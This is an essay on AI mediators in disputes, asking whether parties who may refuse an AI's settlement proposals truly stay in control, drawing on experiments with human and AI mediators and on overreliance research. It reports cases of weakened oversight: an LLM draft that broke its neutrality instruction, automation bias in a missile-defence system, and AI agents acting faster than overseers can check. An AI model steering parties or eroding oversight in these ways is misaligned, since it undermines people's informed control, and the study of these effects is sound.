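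Evidence from civil wars suggests that third parties do better when they stay involved or can punish. Chen, Lyu and Flint (2024) found that peace agreements were more likely to last when international mediators helped both to design them and to carry them out. *Committing to Bargain*, an Emory University dissertation on civil wars mediated by states between 1945 and 1999, found that talks and deals were more likely when the mediator was able and willing to punish a side that bargained in bad faith. Mediators may choose the conflicts that look easiest to settle, however, and Rohner concludes in a survey of this research that a causal effect of mediation has been difficult to establish. The survey does find that peacekeeping troops can play a key role when they are well coordinated with security guarantees, power-sharing and measures to build trust.

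In the dispute over the chairs, the buyer and the seller might each overrate their own case because neither has seen the other's evidence. A mediator who hears both in confidence may then find a refund that both accept. But suppose they agree on a refund of $6,000 in three monthly payments, and the seller intends to stop after the first. The buyer may already suspect this, and a better-informed mediator would still not make the seller pay. The buyer needs someone who holds the remaining $4,000 or can seize it.

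## What would it mean for the parties to stay in control of a non-binding process?

A proposal in a non-binding process takes effect only if both parties accept it. An arbitrator's award, by contrast, binds the loser, and a marketplace that holds the money can pay it out over the loser's objections. There are good reasons to think that requiring both parties to accept leaves them in control. Either one can refuse a bad proposal and carry on as before, so the parties can stop errors before any harm is done. If an AI misreads the photographs of the chairs and proposes a refund of $9,500, the seller will say no, but an arbitrator who made the same mistake could bind the seller to it. And because both parties consent to the outcome, it is their own, even if the AI suggested every term.

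Mediators call the parties' control over the process and its outcome self-determination. In the American professional standards of 1994, which Bruce Meyerson compares with the later version, it meant reaching "a voluntary, uncoerced agreement", and any party could withdraw at any time. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), by the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, expanded the definition to "a voluntary, uncoerced decision in which each party makes free and informed choices", about the process as well as the outcome.

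The right to refuse helps to make a party's choice free, but the party may still be uninformed. The three associations accept that a mediator cannot personally ensure an informed choice, and say mediators should, where appropriate, tell parties how important it is to consult other professionals. They also forbid mediators to undermine self-determination to get a higher settlement rate. AI developers will probably face the same temptation, since the settlement rate is a measure of success that is easy to collect and advertise.

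*LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes a prototype test that shows the difference between free and informed choices. In the test, an invented dispute over a camera that had arrived broken, the seller asked why he should be liable when the postal service was at fault. GPT-4 had instructions to remain neutral and to ask the parties about the camera's model, value and condition. It drafted a message that asked for those facts, but first told the seller that part of the responsibility lay in packaging the camera safely.

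A human mediator would normally read such a draft and could delete the sentence. In an experimental mode, the message would go straight to the parties. Westermann and colleagues note that the parties would be "free to disregard" it but warn that biased or inaccurate messages could still "influence the negotiation towards an unfair outcome". They had no real parties to test this on, but a seller can safely ignore the remark about packaging only if he knows whether it is right, and the researchers built the system for people without legal training, who often don't know which rules apply to them.

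### Mediation in research on cooperative AI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a paper on how AI could help people and machines achieve more together, describes two kinds of mediator. The first is an AI that might serve as a trustworthy mediator between parties who have reasons to deceive each other, and it can leave every decision to them. The second is a trusted third party that is given decision-making power by the parties so that they can rely on each other's promises, and it resembles the executing mediator of game theory.

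Cooperative AI deals mainly with several parties whose preferences all count, and it aims to improve their joint welfare. Dafoe and colleagues say that methods for keeping humans in control of machines are not the field's primary focus. Judged by joint welfare, an AI mediator could do very well even if the parties accepted all its proposals without reading them.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) points out that some promises are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate to AI. The furniture maker who promises three monthly refunds, for example, would be easier to believe if software made the payments and the maker couldn't stop it. People may therefore give up the power to refuse so that others will trust them.

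Hammond and colleagues also warn that keeping a human in the loop "does not itself guarantee control", because an algorithm can distort the human's judgment. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They give the example of an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it and decided to trust it, so the system held the real authority even though they had the formal authority. Parties to a settlement usually have longer to decide, but the case shows that a veto protects people only if they can tell when to use it.

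### What the right to refuse depends on

To stay in control, a party needs a bearable alternative to accepting the proposal. In the dispute over the chairs, a trial would leave the buyer with $3,000 on average and cost the seller $9,000, so the right to refuse protects the buyer only from proposals below $3,000 and the seller only from proposals above $9,000. The $6,000 gap between those limits is the sum of their legal fees. If each side's fees rose to $4,000, the limits would move to $2,000 and $10,000, and a sensible party would accept worse proposals. A buyer who could not afford to sue at all would do better to take $500 than to refuse.

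Experiments can also give parties a poor outside option. In Hale and Gratch's experiment on a dispute over a basketball jersey, the seller lost a bonus of up to $3.00, nearly half of the possible pay, if the talks ended in a walk-away. The human mediators lost their bonuses too, although the *Model Standards* advise against paying mediators according to the result.

A party also needs an independent view of the case, such as a lawyer's advice or knowledge of what similar disputes settled for. AFCC's *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* state that mediation is no substitute for independent legal advice. Without an independent view, a party will catch large errors but miss moderate ones. The seller can see that $9,500 is too much, because even a trial would cost less on average. The seller will find it much harder to see that $6,000 is too much if a well-advised seller would have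 paid $4,000.

People may be less likely to seek a second opinion if they think an AI is impartial. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, people named neutrality and greater fairness than a human as a benefit of AI in legal mediation. In *The Role of AI in Mediation*, a mediator writing for the British mediation organisation CEDR also sees the perceived neutrality of AI-generated options as an advantage, but wants parties to use them only as an aid.

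Parties need time to get a second opinion on a proposal. Under South Carolina Courts' *Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, they must have an opportunity to consider all proposed options. A seller who has to answer before a chat window closes can't show the proposal to a lawyer first, as they could if they had two weeks.

Finally, refusing must not carry a penalty. A penalty is a loss that the process itself adds, unlike a poor outside option. Suppose a court made any buyer who refused a mediator's proposal pay the seller's legal fees as well. The buyer could then expect nothing from a trial ($6,000 minus two sets of fees) and should accept any refund. Virginia Courts' *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology* advises mediators to let people opt out of mediation if they are uncomfortable with the technology, but anyone who refuses the AI in this way may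 lose the human mediator too, which is a less obvious penalty.

Adri, the AI mediator for small claims, meets some of these conditions. Mediation Magazine's article says the parties can go at their own pace and mentions no penalty for voting against a proposal. But Adri does no legal analysis, so the parties have to find out elsewhere whether a proposal is reasonable. The outside option is probably the biggest problem. Adri is meant for disputes too small to justify paying a mediator, so a tenant who rejects its proposal may have no affordable alternative.

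The human mediator who oversees Adri could make up for some of this. But Renee Jackson, the company's founder, expects a mediator with hundreds of cases to leave the smooth ones alone and step into those that stall. A bad proposal that both sides accept would look like a smooth case. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the general problem that AI agents can act faster than the people overseeing them can check.

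### Measuring the weight of a proposal

These conditions make control possible, but you can't tell from them, or from the acceptance rate, how much influence a proposal had. If an AI could predict exactly what the parties would agree on by themselves, and always proposed that, they would accept every time, and the AI would save them time without changing the terms. A low acceptance rate can be just as misleading, because a proposal that the parties reject may still change what they agree on next.

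A better measure is the weight of the proposal, meaning how far the final settlement moves when the suggested settlement moves, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). For a single dispute, it is

weight = (final settlement − settlement without the proposal) ÷ (proposal − settlement without the proposal)

Suppose the buyer and seller would have agreed on a $4,000 refund without the AI. The AI proposes $6,000, and after a little more haggling they settle at $5,600. The proposal was $2,000 above their own figure and moved the settlement by $1,600, so its weight is 0.8.

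| AI's proposal | Do the parties accept it? | Final settlement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | Yes | $6,000 | 1 |
| $6,000 | No, but they settle close to it | $5,600 | 0.8 |
| $6,000 | No, and they ignore it | $4,000 | 0 |
| $4,000 | Yes | $4,000 | Unknown (0 ÷ 0) |

In the second row, the seller has refused the proposal and still pays $1,600 more than it would have without the proposal. This weakens the argument that a bad proposal does little harm. The seller can reject $6,000 but can't return to the earlier negotiation, because the buyer now knows that a neutral adviser thought $6,000 was suitable and may no longer accept $4,000. The seller's remaining alternative is a trial, which is worse than paying $5,600.

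In a real dispute, nobody can observe what the parties would have done without the proposal. Comparing many disputes doesn't solve this. Suppose the AI correctly predicts what the parties would have settled for anyway, and proposes $2,000 in one dispute and $8,000 in another. Settlements will rise dollar for dollar with proposals, and the weight will look like 1 even though the AI influenced nothing.

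Researchers can avoid this by varying the proposal at random. They could give many pairs the same dispute over chairs, with the AI proposing $5,000 to half of them and $7,000 to the rest. If settlements average $4,800 in the first group and $6,400 in the second, the $2,000 difference in proposals produced a $1,600 difference in settlements, so the weight is again 0.8. The researchers don't need to know what any pair would have done alone, because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. Hale and Gratch's experiment can't provide this figure because they varied who mediated, not what the mediator proposed.

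Parties who walk away complicate the calculation. A $7,000 proposal might drive the most stubborn sellers to court. If the researchers then averaged only the disputes that settled, the $7,000 group would consist mostly of sellers who give way easily, and the weight would look too high. The researchers would need to report how many pairs in each group failed to settle. Random proposals are also hard to justify when real money is at stake, though an AI that considers anything from $5,000 to $7,000 reasonable could fairly pick a figure in that range at random.

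### When following advice is a use of control

Parties can give an adviser's recommendation a high weight and still be in control. People who follow a doctor's advice are still making their own decision, and often a better one than they would have made alone. A restaurant owner who has never been in a lawsuit might sensibly accept the figure suggested by an adviser that has learned from thousands of lawsuits.

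Parties may have good reason to follow a proposal even if it reflects no expertise. Hammond and colleagues note that conflict can arise just because there are many reasonable ways to divide something and each side insists on a different one. The buyer and the seller might accept any neutral figure that leaves them both better off than a trial would, just as they might agree to toss a coin to end the dispute.

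Reliance on the AI's advice is informed, rather than a loss of control, if the parties would stop following bad advice. An experiment could test this by varying the quality of the proposals as well as the amounts. Some proposals would rest on a mistake that the parties could spot in their own documents, such as counting 40 wobbly chairs when the delivery note lists only 25 chairs. If sound proposals had a weight of 0.8 and flawed ones 0.2, the parties would be using their right to refuse, whereas a weight of 0.8 for both would mean they were leaving the decision to the AI.

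The same test would help judge attempts to make people trust an AI. The developer of Claudius ADR, writing on Wolters Kluwer's blog, wants the AI's analysis to win the parties' confidence before the AI offers a figure. The analysis could help them judge the figure, or it could just make them more willing to accept it. If it helps them judge, they should end up giving flawed proposals less weight.

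Some people may care about making the decision themselves even when an AI would make a better one. Dafoe and colleagues raise a similar question about democracy: how much do people value voting for its results, and how much for its simplicity and transparency? The *Model Standards* don't specify how much self-determination a party should give up for a better deal.

### One adviser in thousands of disputes

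Even if every party relies on an AI sensibly, the AI may still set the terms for all of them. Suppose one system advises on 10,000 disputes like the one over the chairs, and an update lowers its proposed refunds by $500. If the parties give its proposal a weight of 0.8, each buyer gets $400 less, and the sellers keep an extra $4 million in total. No buyer has acted foolishly, since well-informed people could easily disagree by $400 about what such a claim is worth.

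Human mediators have biases too, but these partly offset each other across disputes, since some mediators favor buyers and others favor sellers. A single AI leans the same way every time. Switching to a competitor may not help, because Hammond and colleagues expect many AI agents to run on a few similar models and therefore share biases. They also warn that a system can work as intended in each case while contributing to serious harm overall.

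The right to refuse is a poor defence against this. A buyer can reject the proposal made to them, but has no say over the other 9,999 and can't see them, because mediation is confidential. The company that runs the AI may be the only one able to notice the pattern.

Having a single adviser has some advantages. Westermann and colleagues hope that every dispute, however small, could have a mediator, and there could never be enough human mediators for that. A single system might also treat similar cases more alike than a hundred mediators would, and an auditor with access to its records could check it for bias much more easily.

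An auditor who measured only the weight of individual proposals could miss part of the AI's influence. If the AI keeps proposing refunds of 60%, buyers and sellers may come to see 60% as normal and settle there without its help. In the example, parties without a proposal would then settle at $6,000 instead of $4,000, and a proposal of $6,000 would seem to change nothing. To detect this, researchers would have to vary the AI's proposals between whole markets and compare what people in each market agree on without one.

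## How far do people follow settlements suggested by human third parties?

Long before AI mediators existed, researchers studied how people respond when a neutral person suggests a settlement they are free to refuse. Suppose a human mediator proposes that the furniture maker refund $6,000 for the wobbly chairs, and both sides accept. Their acceptance has four likely causes, and each implies something different about who is in control.

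The figure may be a focal point, an obvious place to meet. Any refund between $3,000 and $9,000 beats a trial for both sides, and the one the mediator named stands out. It may instead work as an anchor, a first number that pulls later ones towards it even if it is uninformative. A seller who had $4,000 in mind hears $6,000, starts from there and comes down too little. The figure may also contain new information about the likely ruling, if the mediator knows how judges rule in similar cases. Or a party may accept the figure to avoid an expensive trial or punishment for refusing, in which case it might have accepted a very different figure too.

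### Recommendations before a binding ruling

In some American labour disputes, mostly in the public sector, a fact-finder investigates and issues a formal recommendation that either side may refuse. If they don't settle, an arbitrator or a legislature may then impose terms. Economists had reasons to expect the recommendation to make settlement more likely, because it creates a focal point, but also less likely, because it reduces the uncertainty that encourages cautious people to settle. If an arbitrator might award anything from $2,000 to $10,000, a cautious buyer and seller will each give something up to avoid the gamble. Once a fact-finder has shown them that the award will be close to $6,000, waiting for it is less risky, so they have less reason to settle.

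Dickinson and Hunnicutt (2005), in *Does fact-finding promote settlement?*, tested these ideas on 104 students. Each pair bargained over $2.00 in 20 three-minute rounds, exchanging only numbers through a computer. Players knew what each number was worth to themselves but not to the other side, so they could not look for an equal split. In five rounds, both got nothing if they failed to agree. In another five, a computerised arbitrator imposed a split drawn at random from a bell curve centred on equal shares. In the remaining ten, the computer also interrupted the bargaining halfway through with a recommendation drawn from the same curve. Players knew that the final ruling would give this recommendation a weight of either 20% or 80%.

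Pairs settled more often when the procedure included a recommendation than when it went straight to arbitration, but many settled before seeing the recommendation.

| Weight of the recommendation in the ruling | Agreed before seeing it | Agreed after seeing it | Went to arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 106 rounds | 77 rounds | 75 rounds |
| 80% | 115 rounds | 59 rounds | 86 rounds |

In more than 40% of these rounds, the players reached an agreement before they knew the recommendation, so they cannot have been following it. Dickinson and Hunnicutt noticed a burst of agreements just before the computer was due to interrupt. The approaching recommendation seems to have worked partly as a deadline.

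Among pairs that saw a recommendation with an 80% weight, more went to arbitration than settled. This fits the worry that removing uncertainty about the ruling makes people less likely to settle, since these players already knew most of it. The evidence is weak because the pairs still bargaining at the halfway point were probably the stubborn ones, and the overall difference in disputes between the two weights could be due to chance (p = 0.33). For pairs of two men, an 80% recommendation led to about as many disputes as no recommendation, while pairs that included a woman settled more often. The players were anonymous, and the researchers had not predicted this difference.

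Two-thirds of the agreements that followed a recommendation were within 30 cents of it. This is weak evidence that the recommendations changed the terms, because most of them were close to an equal split and many pairs would have settled near there anyway. A better test uses only the recommendations that were at least 30 cents from an equal split. When the ruling would give the recommendation an 80% weight, 11 of 21 agreements were within 30 cents of it, and when the weight was 20%, 9 of 24 were. If pairs had ignored the recommendations, and their agreements had varied as widely as the recommendations did, about 30% would have landed that close by chance.

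Dickinson and Hunnicutt find that a recommendation draws people toward it both when it predicts the arbitrator's ruling and when it doesn't, but only the first effect is clearly larger than chance would produce. A focal point should attract people in either case, so a stronger pull when the recommendation predicts the ruling looks more like a response to information.

### A suggestion that the arbitrator ignores

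In *Nonbinding Recommendations*, Dickinson and Hunnicutt ran a larger version to separate the causes, in which the arbitrator sometimes gave the suggestion no weight. Seventy-seven pairs played the same game under different arrangements. In most arrangements with arbitration, the arbitrator also considered the players' final offers, and relied on them more when they were closer together.

| If the players failed to agree | Suggestion halfway through? | Rounds that ended in a dispute |
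|---|---|---|
| Both got nothing | No | 11% |
| Both got nothing | Yes | 11% |
| Arbitrator ruled, ignoring their final offers | No | 40% |
| Arbitrator ruled, considering their final offers | No | 50% |
| Same arbitrator | Yes, with no weight in the ruling | 36% |
| Same arbitrator | Yes, with 20% weight | 42% |
| Same arbitrator | Yes, with 50% weight | 43% |
| Same arbitrator | Yes, with 80% weight | 37% |

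The cost of refusing had by far the largest effect. When failure meant losing the whole $2.00, players nearly always settled, with or without a suggestion. Arbitration cost them nothing in this experiment, so they used it freely. Real arbitration has fees, so the gap is probably smaller in practice.

The most informative comparison is between 50% without the suggestion and 36% with it. The arbitrator behaved identically in both arrangements, so only the suggestion or chance can explain the drop. After adjusting for each pair's history of disputes, the difference falls just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.06). The 50% is also based on only 100 rounds, and the arbitrator who ignored the final offers produced 40% without any suggestion. If the true figure without a suggestion is in the mid-40s for both arbitrators, which is consistent with the data, the suggestion helped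 less than it seems.

Dickinson and Hunnicutt attribute the drop in disputes to suggestions correcting the players' optimism. In a related experiment, buyers and sellers each expected the arbitrator to favour them by about eight cents. A suggestion from a neutral source would move both expectations towards the middle. When no ruling would follow, the players had no forecast to correct, and the suggestion made no difference to the number of disputes. If suggestions worked by anchoring the players to a number, they should have reduced disputes in that case too, so Dickinson and Hunnicutt conclude that suggestions mainly change what people expect from the arbitrator.

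This argument has two weaknesses. Disputes were already down to 11%, so an anchor could not have reduced them much further. The players had also seen 100 sample rulings, a graph and the average before they began, so they should have learned nothing from one more number from the same source. If the suggestion corrected their optimism, it did so by reminding them of what they had already been told.

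The suggestions were random, as in the ideal test of the proposal's weight, so the published results allow a rough estimate of that weight. In the equation Dickinson and Hunnicutt fitted to the agreed settlements, raising the seller's suggested share by 10 cents raised the agreed share by nearly 3 cents when arbitration could follow. That is a weight of about 0.27, near the middle of the range. When failing to agree meant getting nothing, the weight was only about 0.09.

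The programmed arbitrator's rule gave the suggestions an average weight of about 0.29, with the rest going to its random draw. The players may therefore have followed a suggestion about as far as the ruling would have, which is another sign that they used it as information. The match could be a coincidence, because the equation explains only about 5% of the variation in what pairs agreed on and combines suggestions that the arbitrator would ignore with others that it would largely adopt. But the estimate is far below 1. The suggestions seem to have helped some pairs settle while leaving most of the terms to the players.

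One result fits none of the four causes. After Dickinson and Hunnicutt allowed for the pairs' histories, a suggestion with a 50% weight led to as many disputes as no suggestion. Their theory could not explain this, but their best guess is that splitting the ruling evenly between two independent draws made arbitration feel safer from the start, so players were in less of a hurry to settle.

If people follow a recommendation because it predicts the eventual ruling, they should follow recommendations less when those predictions become unreliable. In New York, public-sector disputes went first to a fact-finder, who recommended a settlement, and then to a legislative body. One observer predicted in 1969 that legislators would learn to ignore the recommendations, and Dickinson and Hunnicutt cite later research that found they had done so in at least some parts of government.

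### Advice with and without the power to punish

The students above had to divide money. In other disputes, both sides would gain by cooperating, but each is tempted to cheat. *Mediation and Conflict Prevention* (Eisenkopf and Bächtiger, 2013) found that third parties prevented most such conflicts if they could credibly threaten punishment. An earlier working paper, *Mediation and Conflict Management* (Eisenkopf, 2009), gives detailed results.

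Two players shared a pool of 20 virtual balls. A ball was worth 1 point to anyone who took it in the first round, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. Any ball still there at the end was worth 4 points, which the players split. If both left the pool alone, each earned 40 points. But a player who expected the other to hold back could take everything in the last round and earn 60.

A third person was paid the average of what the two players earned, and her powers varied by group. In some groups she could talk to the players, sending both the same opening message and then chatting with each separately. In some groups she could punish them by taking away points after each round, at a cost to herself. That power makes her partly an enforcer, although Eisenkopf calls her a mediator throughout.

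| Third party | Groups in which someone took balls | Average points of the worse-off player in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the players could not talk | 92% | 15 |
| None, but the players talked directly | About 60% | About 8 |
| Silent bystander | 100% | 14 |
| Could talk | About 60% | About 8 |
| Could punish | 100% | 13 |
| Could talk and punish | 14% | 19 |

Most mediators used their opening message to recommend leaving the pool alone, and people mostly complied at first. Only 7% of players took balls in the first round when the mediator could talk, compared with 37% when she stayed silent. Purely selfish players should have ignored her, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The experiment comes close to testing advice alone, which the studies of LLM agents did not do. Advice alone kept roughly four in ten groups of human players cooperating to the end.

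In the other groups, someone usually broke the agreement in the last round, when doing so gained them the most. These breakdowns hurt the losing player more than conflicts did in groups that received no advice. Where nobody could talk, both players tended to grab early, and the worse-off one still got about 14 points. Where the mediator could talk but not punish, the advice made players trust each other, and the cooperative player left the balls in place while the other emptied the pool, often after promising not to.

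Players used the mediator's messages largely as a focal point, to predict what the other player was likely to do. But direct talk between the players worked about equally well, so a neutral source added little. In the laboratory test by Casella and colleagues, human mediators did worse than direct talk. The penalty for refusing kept people cooperating until the end. In 22 groups, a mediator with the power to punish threatened to use it in her opening message, and no player in those groups emptied the pool. Mediators chose whether to make threats, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

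Eisenkopf also describes a group that knowingly followed bad advice. Nineteen balls were left after the first round, and the mediator told both players to wait, then take nine each in the last round. The players pointed out that they would earn more by leaving the pool alone. She reassured each of them that the other would go along with the plan, and both followed it. Each earned 29 points from those balls instead of 38, almost a quarter less. The mediator lost money too, so she probably made a mistake rather than misled them on purpose. This is one group out of dozens, and the players may have been wary of the mediator because she could punish them, but they were free to ignore her advice.

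### What court figures can show

Real disputes have higher stakes than a $2.00 laboratory game, but their statistics are much harder to interpret. Vidal, Kaasa and Harmon (2019), in *Process and Outcomes of a Court-Administered Civil Mediation Program*, found that 78% of the civil cases assigned to mediation settled and 5% went to trial. Only 12% settled at the mediation itself, while 45% settled before any mediation took place and 21% after it, so the 78% is not a success rate for mediators. About half of the cases never had a mediation session, so roughly one in four of those that had one settled there.

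The programme may still have helped bring about some of the other settlements. A mediation date can serve as a deadline, as the halfway recommendation did in the laboratory, and a mediator's remarks can influence the parties weeks later. But the parties also faced the cost of a trial, which alone could explain many settlements. The figures don't include what the mediators suggested, so we can't tell from them whether any suggestion changed the terms.

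American courts also send some civil cases to non-binding arbitration. An arbitrator hears a short version of the case and issues an award, which becomes final unless one side asks for a new trial by a deadline, so silence counts as acceptance, unlike in mediation. Some courts charge costs to a party that demands a new trial and then does no better than the award. A party may therefore let an award stand because it missed the deadline or wants to avoid the costs, even if it thinks the arbitrator was wrong.

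The share of cases in which someone demands a new trial can overstate how often parties reject an arbitrator's award. If 100 awards lead to 60 demands but only 5 trials, the refusal rate is 60% counted by demands and 5% counted by trials. Many of the other 55 demands may have been a way to keep negotiating. If those cases then settled close to the award, it had a lot of influence despite the formal refusal, but if they settled far from it, it did little more than give the parties something to argue about. Finding out which happened would require at least comparing the awards with the eventual settlements, which are often confidential.

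Confidentiality is an even bigger obstacle to studying mediators' proposals. *Inside the Caucus* (Klerman and Klerman, 2015) gets around it by analysing a mediator's own notes on more than 400 employment disputes, such as claims of discrimination or wrongful dismissal. Klerman and Klerman call it a case study because all the disputes had the same mediator. Even complete records of accepted proposals would be weak evidence of influence, because mediators choose figures that they expect both sides to accept.

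### Pressure in international crises

Some mediators between states host talks and carry messages, while others are great powers that can offer aid or send armies. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) uses data on crises from 1918 to 2001 to compare three styles of mediation. Facilitators help the parties communicate, and formulators propose terms. Manipulators also use rewards and threats to change what each side gains by refusing.

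Manipulation had the strongest effect on whether the parties reached a formal agreement and on whether mediation helped to end the crisis. Facilitation did most to reduce tension over the long run. Formulation, the style closest to a mediator's proposal, was not the most effective on any of the three measures. This again suggests that what parties stand to lose by refusing matters more for getting an agreement than well-chosen terms do. However, the comparison covers only whether states agreed, not how far a proposal changed the terms they agreed on.

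Related work mostly supports the short-term part of this. *Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003) combined historical data with experiments on human subjects and found that manipulation managed crises better than facilitation alone. *Crisis managers but not conflict resolvers* (Quinn, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2013) studied ethnic conflicts within African states. It found that mediators were very effective in the short term, especially when they were more intrusive, but had no significant effect on whether violence returned. A research review by EBA (2017), a Swedish government committee that evaluates foreign aid, associates coercive mediation with faster agreements and facilitative mediation with more durable ones.

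One plausible reason is that an agreement reached under pressure lasts only as long as the pressure. A government that signs to keep its aid has no reason to comply once the mediator loses interest. But great powers may use threats in the crises that gentler mediators have failed to settle, which are the most likely to flare up again whatever anyone does. If so, part of the apparent difference between pressure and quiet diplomacy comes from differences between the crises in which they are used. Inman, Kishi and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Influences on Mediation in International Crises*, mention a related argument by Bercovitch and Gartner that how much the mediator's style matters depends on how intense the dispute is.

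## How far do people follow an AI's suggestions?

When Dickinson and Hunnicutt showed random suggestions to students who were bargaining, the agreed terms shifted by roughly a quarter as much as the suggestion did. Nobody seems to have published the same test with an AI mediator. In a few recent experiments, people could refuse an AI's proposal, but these experiments compared the AI with a human or with no mediator, and did not vary its terms at random. They show how often people accept an AI's proposal, which is easier to measure than how much the proposal changes what they agree to.

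### Experiments in which an AI proposes terms

The highest acceptance rate comes from a study by Yang and Nyarko, in which pairs agreed on the sale of a web domain and an LLM then proposed a revised deal. Both sides accepted the revision in 65 of 75 pairs, and only one side accepted in another nine, so 139 of the 150 people accepted.

The original deal stood if either side refused the AI's proposal, so it shows what the parties would have agreed on without the AI. The AI had almost no measurable influence on price, because in 73 of the 75 pairs it proposed the price the parties had already agreed on, and accepting that price was not deference to the AI. It had a lot of influence on the other terms. Only 12 of the original deals contained any term besides the price, while all 75 proposals did. Most proposals set a closing date, a payment method or a rule on who pays the transfer fees, and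 the parties had to accept or reject the whole package. People readily followed the AI on matters they had not thought to negotiate, but the experiment can't show whether they would have accepted a proposal that moved $500 from one of them to the other.

*Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (2025) comes closer to an ordinary dispute. In this web experiment on court-connected mediation, 1,000 participants reacted to a chatbot mediator, a settlement plan drafted by an AI, or human versions of these. They often judged the AI's plans fairer and more accurate than the human ones, but neither the chatbot nor the AI-drafted plan significantly changed their willingness to accept the proposal.

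The other direct tests provide little evidence about deference. In the undergraduate thesis *AI vs. Human Mediation in Negotiations*, Li (2025) had an AI suggest a more even split to pairs whose first offer had failed. Of 45 pairs, 44 eventually agreed, but so did all 25 pairs with no mediator, so the AI could not have improved on their agreement rate. In the quarrel over the basketball jersey, Hale and Gratch found no reliable difference in walk-aways between an AI mediator, a human mediator and no mediator.

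### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by a team at Google DeepMind, reports the best-known experiment in AI mediation, which did not involve money. It describes a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The system writes a statement that a small group of people with opposed views might all endorse, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

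Each member first writes a short opinion. One LLM drafts many candidate statements, for example 32, and a second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election and shows the group the leading candidates. The members then vote themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system drafts revised statements in the same way, and the members vote again. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, reports that the simulated election contributed most to how highly people endorsed the statements.

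The experiments had 5,734 participants, who preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. This modest lead shows that people liked the text, but not that they followed it. The changes in opinion are more relevant. Groups became less divided after working with the AI, while groups without mediation did not.

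Those shifts might reflect deference to the AI, or people might have changed their minds because they had read a clear account of everyone's reasons. In a sample chosen to represent the UK population, separate groups moved in the same direction on certain topics, which fits either explanation. The same argument may have won each time on its merits, or the groups may have moved together because one system wrote all their statements. The system also had a bias that participants could hardly have noticed. Tessler and colleagues say that it weighed majority and minority views in proportion at first, but gave the minority too much weight after processing the critiques.

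The preference rates probably overstate how readily people would accept an AI's compromise over money. Someone who endorses a statement about the voting age gives up nothing, while a furniture maker who endorses a $6,000 refund has to pay it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to search for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, because Habermas did not think discussion should be steered towards agreement. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a newer system that hands more of the work to AI. An AI agent interviews each person, stores the answers and writes that person's opinion whenever a new question comes up. People can edit what their agent wrote, and the system then recalculates the group's position. Someone who never checks what the AI wrote has in effect accepted both the group's statement and the opinion attributed to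 them.

Acceptance rates cover only people who agreed to take part, and some people would rather not. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if an AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They had not seen what an AI would write, and in the court mediation experiment people's initial scepticism fell notably once they had gone through the process. But if the most sceptical tenants refuse to open a chat with an AI mediator, the acceptance rate among the rest will overstate how readily tenants in general would follow its suggestions.

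### When the advice is wrong

Research on advice uses a measure much like the weight of a proposal, called the "weight of advice". *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that it is how far people shift from their own first answer towards the adviser's. Experiments that use it usually involve one person and a question with a correct answer, so researchers can check whether people stop following an AI that is wrong.

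In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

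The 80% exaggerates the chatbot's influence because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway, so accuracy is a fairer measure. People with no chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. People with access to one got 71% right when it was correct and 32% right when it was wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they didn't ask it. If the people who asked would otherwise have done as well as those with no chatbot, correct advice fixed about 85% of the answers they would have got wrong, and wrong advice spoiled about 60% of those they would have got right. People used some judgement, but not nearly enough to protect themselves. They were also more confident with the chatbot, at 77 on a 100-point scale compared with 65 without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

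In a second experiment, people followed wrong advice about as often with no time limit (75%) as with a 30-second limit (72%). In a third, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), this made people far more likely to override bad advice. A party to a settlement has plenty at stake but seldom gets such feedback, since a buyer who accepts $6,000 for the chairs, for example, will never find out what a judge would have awarded.

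Refusing a settlement is more like declining to answer a question than giving a different answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, that their AI nearly always got wrong. In the third experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

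| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 38 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 74 |

People who had the AI and money at stake lost about six cents per question on average, though they would have lost nothing by declining to answer every time. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared unasked, as a mediator's proposal may. With money at stake, people who had the AI answered "I don't know" 7% of the time, compared with 39% when there was no AI.

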